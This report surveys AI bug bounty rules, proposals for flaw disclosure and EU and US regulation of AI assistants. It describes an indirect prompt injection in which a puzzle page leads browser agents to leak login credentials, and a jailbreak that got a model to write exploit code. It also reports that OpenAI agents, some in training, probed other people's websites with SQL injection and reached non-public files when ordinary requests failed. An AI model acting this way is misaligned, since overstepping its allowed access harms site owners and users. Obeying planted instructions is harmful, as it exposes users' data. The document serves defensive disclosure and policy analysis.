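A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, and its rules show what the vendor regards as a flaw. Most programs exclude jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Vendors' rules differ on indirect prompt injection, which, unlike a jailbreak, targets someone other than the attacker.

| Vendor | Rules as of | Does indirect prompt injection count? |
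|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Yes, if it makes an agent do harm or leak data at least half the time |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Not mentioned; the programme covers code and infrastructure |
| Google | October 2025 | Yes, if it causes harm such as leaking a victim's data or altering their account |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | April 2026 | Yes, if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker |
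| Perplexity | No single date | It has acted on some reports and closed others |

In March, OpenAI (2026) created a separate safety bounty for problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. In 2024, it had closed Rehberger's report of a memory attack as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. The new bounty requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time, which spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes. But this threshold is high enough to exclude an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who used it on 1,000 people could expect about 100 victims.

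Anthropic's bounty excludes problems with "model content and responses". It is unclear whether this rule excludes a planted email that makes Claude forward someone's inbox, since the model's response causes the harm but the software around it carries out the action. Anthropic does pay for some such reports, though not much. Guan received $100, the same amount Anthropic offers for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation.

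Anthropic also treats features in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, presumably because early versions have many known faults. But Brave and Wardle found flaws in other vendors' products within weeks or days of release, and users can connect their real accounts to a beta. Microsoft (2025) took the opposite approach in December 2025, when it made all its online services eligible for bug bounties by default, with new ones eligible from release.

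Google pays researchers for AI flaws according to what the attack does to the victim, which avoids arguments about whether the model or the code was at fault. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Rewards reach $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek.

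Microsoft likewise considers a flaw's effect in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which offers $250 to $30,000. It excludes attacks that harm only the user who tricks Copilot. It may also refuse reports of flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", or of types of flaw for which it is already working on a broad fix. Anthropic has a similar rule for attacks that get around Claude Code's approval requests. Such rules save the vendor from paying repeatedly for one weakness, but they reduce the incentive to look for new variants while the weakness remains unfixed.

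After the Brave case, Perplexity's spokesperson described its bug bounty program as "pretty robust", PPC Land reported. Perplexity's decisions on reported flaws are hard to predict. It rated Zenity's file attack critical, declined the Washington researchers' report, and closed LayerX's report of an attack that OpenAI chose to fix.

### One puzzle, six products

LayerX published that attack on 29 June 2026 under the name BioShocking. It allows a rare comparison of vendors because the same method worked on five browsers (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

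LayerX built a web page with a puzzle themed on the video game *BioShock*, in which the player obeys orders without knowing why. The user asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle began with simple sums and rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learned that ordinary rules did not apply. The last step was to copy text from another page, which redirected the agent to a code repository where the user was logged in. The text there contained login details. All six agents that LayerX tested copied these details into the puzzle, which sent them to the attacker.

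This was a proof of concept in a controlled environment. LayerX does not say how many times it tested each product, so the result shows that all six could fail but not how often.

| Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
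| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |

The outcomes differed widely for a single technique, probably more because of how each company handles reports than because of the flaw itself, although the attack may have been more reliable on some products than on others. LayerX judged the outcomes itself. It gives no fix dates and does not explain how it established that Anthropic's patch had failed. LayerX sells browser security, and Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, has bought it.

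LayerX waited eight months after most of its reports before publishing, while the Washington researchers allowed about 60 days. In those eight months, LayerX obtained one working fix, for a browser that OpenAI retired about six weeks later.

### Proposals for a common system

LayerX had to contact six companies about one technique. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and their co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* to make this kind of reporting easier. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) sets out their three proposals.

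They would give researchers a standard form for describing a flaw, with rules of good faith such as not harming users and respecting their privacy. Vendors would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and not to ban their accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of what each one did. The researchers argue that this matters more for AI than for most software because flaws often carry over between models built in similar ways. According to the Knight Institute, the 34 authors include specialists in law, policy, machine learning and security.

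Legal protection would help researchers because testing an assistant often means breaking its terms of use. The proposal covers account bans as well as lawsuits because a ban can stop the work just as effectively. Anthropic already promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it alone decides what counts as good faith, and its promise does not cover account bans.

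Such a promise has limits. An earlier proposal, AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, would protect only researchers who follow the vendor's disclosure policy and can justify their actions in court if necessary. If the policy requires silence until the vendor agrees to publication, a researcher who publishes details of a flaw the vendor has neglected could lose the protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe stricter terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Participants must sign agreements that can keep them silent even after a fix, and it is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

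Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI, software that implements part of the proposal, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (July 2026). Users fill in six required fields, with up to 30 in all, and choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. Filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more, and the 12 existing systems they surveyed ask for different information. FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive its reports. It would have saved LayerX some work in filing reports, but it could not have made the three companies that didn't respond reply. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to a dozen recipients also increases the risk of a leak.

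### Agents that probed other people's websites

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that tried to break into other people's websites without any attacker telling them to. Their report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, comes from Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems. A bounty on an assistant's features would be unlikely to reveal this danger. It also differs from most of the cases so far, in which somebody attacked an assistant or its user.

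The evidence was in the public records of urlquery.net, which opens web addresses for its users and checks them for threats. Agents had been using it since at least March 2026 to fetch pages they could not reach directly. Their tasks seem to have been routine searches for facts and figures. In three cases, when ordinary requests failed, the agents looked for security weaknesses.

Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes three incidents. On 25 and 26 May, agents seeking a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library sent seven probes, including attempts at SQL injection. On 28 May, an agent looking for education figures sent 12 such probes to Data USA, a public statistics site. On 20 and 21 June, agents looking for data on medicines ran into an anti-bot barrier at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, switched to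 a test server and downloaded a public file from it.

Cable and colleagues used shared targets, methods and timing to link the Data USA and Australian cases to a large group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They could not tie the New Mexico case to OpenAI as directly. They saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but urlquery.net also allows private scans, which would not appear in the public records.

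A separate Australian case went further. On 18 June, an OpenAI model in training reached non-public files in a portal for Medicare statistics, according to the Australian government, which said the portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI informed the agency responsible on 10 September, 12 weeks later and 13 days before Transluce published. The date OpenAI first noticed is not public. A week after the first report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, reported two more failed attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and one against Canada's national library and archives.

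At least some of this activity came from models in training, so it does not show that ChatGPT does the same for its customers. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned to get around obstacles over several training runs, but their evidence does not prove it. The risk for products is that a model rewarded for finding an answer may treat getting past a security barrier as part of the task. GPT-6.1 Astra had a related fault when OpenAI withheld it.

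The owners of these websites were not OpenAI's customers and could not have switched anything off. Older defences still work against agents. For example, a site that uses parameterised queries resists SQL injection whether a person or an agent attempts it.

### More reports than people can check

Someone has to read all of these reports, and their number is growing quickly. Vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026, reported by Greig, 2026, in *Google*). AI tools that search for flaws are a major reason for the increase.

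Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of these flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Identifying those few in time is difficult. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers began exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Google also counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, half of them in frameworks that developers use to build and run agents. These totals omit many flaws in hosted assistants, for the same reason that such flaws lack CVEs.

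Checking a suspected flaw now takes longer than finding one. Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in other people's software and lists 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Reports of prompt injection can take longer to check than most because the model's output varies, so one failed attempt to reproduce the flaw proves little.

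The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reported in August that large vendors have reacted in different ways. Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record $20 million or more in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million paid to 344, although it had also widened its rules. Google cut rewards for routine finds in Android and Chrome and kept its highest rewards for work that AI cannot yet do. Apple limited how many reports a researcher can file. The security firm Bynario had already reached that limit, after filing 50 reports in three weeks, when it found a serious flaw in macOS, so it could not report the flaw until Apple got in touch.

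Vendors can have another company sort reports of flaws, but then a report may never reach the vendor. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers could leak data when it displayed a model's output. Bugcrowd, which sorts reports for OpenAI, closed the case as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, OpenAI had never seen the report and confirmed the flaw only after PromptArmor had published it.

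## What regulators review, and when

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes vendors get official approval before launching a general-purpose AI assistant. Regulators can act after launch, and some laws require vendors to report attacks. But many of the newest rules concern a different danger from the ones described so far.

These rules cover dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or hack a power company. Product security rules concern whether a product protects its users. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still forward its user's mail to a stranger, so passing one kind of review is weak evidence that it would pass the other.

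### Data protection law and Italy's ban

The first time a regulator stopped ChatGPT, a security flaw was part of the reason. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. By the end of the month, Italy's data protection authority had temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not reporting the leak to it, and OpenAI challenged the fine.

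The authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. A company must protect the data with security that suits the risk. Before it starts any processing that is likely to be high-risk, it must write an assessment, and it must review the assessment when the risk changes. A new feature such as memory or a mail connector would probably require a review. But the company does the assessment itself, and must consult the regulator before processing starts only if it can't reduce a high risk.

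After a breach, the company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act sets explicit security requirements, but few apply to an ordinary assistant. The strictest are for "high-risk" systems, such as those sold for screening job applicants or assessing credit. The vendor must make such a system resistant to outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, and the system must be checked for compliance before it is sold. For most high-risk uses, the vendor does this check itself. An assistant that reads mail and shops for its user is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

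The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with an amending law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law's text on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The new rules that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover banned kinds of AI and the marking of AI-generated content, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

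A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, when all of them apply at once. A vendor that added a mail connector to a hiring assistant in 2028 might therefore face a full assessment that it could have avoided by leaving the product unchanged. Few AI products stay the same for long, so this exemption may matter less for them than for machinery.

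Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to test them for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The tests include simulated attacks, so they could reveal a weakness to planted instructions, but they aren't a review of each browser or connector the developer later builds around the model.

The amending law also gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for assistants that run on a model from the same company or group, as ChatGPT does. If a national authority asks the Office to act on one of these products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, more than twice as long as Muse took to gain ten million accounts.

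### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to a general law on product security. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A manufacturer must report when attackers exploit a vulnerability in its product or when a severe incident affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, followed by a fuller notification (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*). A researcher's proof of concept does not count as exploitation, because the definition requires a malicious actor. Based on the public evidence, none of the eight flaws in the previous section's table would have required an exploitation report, even if the duty had existed at the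 time.

It is less clear which hosted assistants the Act covers. It applies to software and hardware products together with their "remote data processing solutions", according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. These are, roughly, the manufacturer's own online services that the product needs to work. An assistant that people use only through a website is therefore probably outside the Act. If the vendor also offers a phone or desktop app, the app is a product, and the Act probably covers the servers it depends on too. A vendor with an app could therefore have to report a server flaw that a vendor with only a website would not.

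The European Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. It is 84 pages long and includes 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess a product's security risks before selling it, and must not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Makers of browsers and password managers must either follow recognised standards or bring in an outside assessor. This requirement could cover a product like Comet.

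The Act also has the clearest rule on new features, requiring a new assessment for any "substantial modification." According to its preamble, added features typically enlarge the attack surface. A security fix that leaves the product's purpose unchanged normally doesn't count as a substantial modification. In most cases, though, the manufacturer decides whether a change is substantial and then does the assessment.

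### American checks on powerful models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that lets the US government examine some models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

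A model's capabilities in a cyberattack trigger the review, so connecting an already released model to Gmail would not restart it. The details could differ from this description because the White House has kept the framework secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Amazon researchers had then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both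 models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

According to Anthropic, all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

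The withdrawal shows that the government can switch off a hosted AI product within hours. But the government acted on what a user could make the model do to others, and nobody had claimed that Fable 5 put its own users' data at risk. The order came as an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so other companies can't tell from it what would lead to a similar order.

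### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

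On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Perplexity and Microsoft are not among them.

The controls should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. That covers cases like the OpenAI agents that probed other people's websites, but not an assistant that leaks its user's mail after reading a planted instruction. An auditor could choose to test for such leaks too. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint one auditor for all the companies. Two audits may therefore cover very different things.

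### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

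New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers.

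None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. They also focus on what a model can do, so adding a connector to an unchanged model would be unlikely to trigger a new report. An annual audit in Illinois could still find weak security practices, but it could miss a short-lived product such as OpenAI's Atlas browser, which existed for less than ten months.

### American rules on product security

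The US has no federal law that sets security requirements for AI assistants in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose security is unreasonably poor or whose promises about it are false, but it usually acts after harm or a complaint. Every state has a law requiring notice of data breaches. These laws generally cover listed kinds of data, such as bank account numbers, so they may not cover a stolen note about someone's divorce.

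Meta has a stricter duty under a 2020 FTC order. It must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release and record its decisions. This should cover Muse and each feature Meta adds to it. Meta carries out the reviews itself, and an outside assessor periodically examines the whole programme.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, works directly on agent security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative on standards for them. An earlier experiment by the center's predecessor shows why a common test would help. When testers wrote new attacks for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate of the best attack rose from 11% to 81%. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it could still affect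 them if customers require vendors to follow it or courts use it to judge whether a company's security was reasonable.

### One flaw under each regime

Suppose a large vendor's assistant stores memories about its users and reads web pages. A flaw lets a hostile page make the assistant send those memories to the page's owner, much as in Tenable's demonstrations. The assistant runs on the vendor's own model, and people in Europe and the US use it through a website and a phone app. In the first case, a researcher finds the flaw using a test account. In the second, criminals find it first and steal the memories of 20,000 people. The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 apply to each case.

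| Regime | Test required before release? | Report required? | Penalty for the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The vendor's own risk assessment, probably | Probably not for the researcher's test; yes after the theft | Possible for poor security, even without a theft |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No | No | No |
| AI Act, powerful models | Tests of the model, but not specifically for this flaw | Only if the theft counts as a serious incident | Only for neglecting duties about the model |
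| Cyber Resilience Act | Not until December 2027 | Yes after the theft, if the app brings the servers within the Act | Possible for failing to report |
| June 2026 order | No | No | No |
| September accord | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Not for this flaw | Almost certainly not | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| FTC and state breach laws | Generally no, though Meta must do its own review | After the theft, depending on the data | Possible |
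| NIST guidance | No | No | No |

The vendor would probably not have to report the researcher's version to any regulator. It could fix the flaw on its servers without mentioning it, as vendors often do, and regulators would not learn of a weakness that might also exist in other companies' products.

After the theft, the vendor would have 24 hours to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act and 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Both periods start when the vendor becomes aware of the problem. An attack that leaves its evidence in ordinary-looking web requests, as Tenable's did, could go on for months before either period begins. The theft would also be a crime, and the June order directs US prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

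In 2028, the Cyber Resilience Act would also require a risk assessment before release. A competent assessment of an assistant that combines memory with web access should consider this attack, but it might miss the specific flaw. The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would not apply to a flaw nobody had found.

### Should products need approval first?

The main argument for requiring approval before launch is that the current rules act too late for products that spread this fast. A review before launch could have caught the hidden setting in Muse's Mac app. Trail of Bits' audit of Comet shows that outside testing at that stage can work, but Perplexity commissioned it voluntarily, and a less careful company could skip such testing. A reviewer with legal powers could also require the fixes to be retested.

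De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. De Mooy considers similar review of powerful AI models reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds, fixed time limits and clear accountability. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

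Opponents fear delay and arbitrary decisions. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Fable order amounted to the mandatory approval that the June order had ruled out, with even less process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It objects to the secrecy and the use of export controls, and calls for Congress to pass a law that sets out a clear public process.

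The Fable case is limited evidence about product approval, because the government was reviewing capabilities and had no established procedure. Even a fair procedure would have practical difficulties. If a vendor changes its product every week and a review takes 30 days, the verdict applies to a version that is about four updates old. Requiring approval for every update would also delay fixes, such as OpenAI's repair of the agent-builder flaw, which took four days. In the earlier invented example with a thousand victims a day, a 30-day wait for a fix would mean 30,000 more victims.

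Regulators could exempt security fixes, much as the Cyber Resilience Act does. But a fix can change how a product behaves. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, a security measure, blocked legitimate work more often. A vendor could also label an ordinary update as a fix to avoid review. Regulators could instead let vendors release fixes immediately and have the reviewer examine them afterwards.

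The standard an assistant would have to meet to pass a review is also unclear. If the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, no reviewer can certify that a product is immune to it. A reviewer could instead set a maximum attack success rate, but a pass would show only that the product stayed within that limit against the reviewer's own attacks.

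A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems by requiring outside review when a product gains a new kind of access, such as reading mail or making payments, but not for weekly changes. The reviewer could check limits that ordinary software enforces, for example whether a payment can go through without the user's approval. Such checks are easier to repeat than tests of a model's judgement. The rule would have covered the launch of workspace agents, but not a later bug in an approved feature, so reporting and bug bounties would still be necessary.

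### Amazon's block on Muse

Website owners can restrict agents without waiting for a regulator. On 20 September 2026, 12 days after Muse's launch, users who tried to shop on Amazon through it got a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block that night. According to Digital Trends, Amazon was not responding to Wardle's disclosure of the Mac flaw, which came around the same time.

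Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use Amazon's store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and keep customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Both claims about login details could be true, since Meta's servers can hold a password that the model never reads.

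Amazon relied on its terms of use, which bind the shopper who agreed to them but not Meta, because its other options were weak. In August, a federal appeals court had ruled against Amazon in its case over Perplexity's Comet, finding that under anti-hacking law the user, not the AI company, accesses Amazon's computers. Websites can also list unwanted programs in a file called robots.txt, but this works only if the program has a published name and follows the file's instructions. Muse has no such name, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, and Meta had announced that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity.

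Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, but it also has a commercial motive. It earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages, and it has its own shopping agents. Shopify, which runs online stores for other companies, made the opposite choice and confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform.

A block like Amazon's can prevent harm quickly, but only on the site that imposes it. Muse could still read its users' mail and shop on other sites. If agents identified themselves, shops could also take milder measures than a ban, such as confirming an agent's orders with the customer.

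Companies that hold people's data can also set conditions. Google requires many outside services to pass an independent security assessment before they can read Gmail, and to repeat it regularly. A service that wants a new kind of sensitive access has to apply again, so a new feature can trigger another review. But the assessment mainly covers ordinary software security, so an AI assistant could pass and still follow an instruction in a stranger's email.
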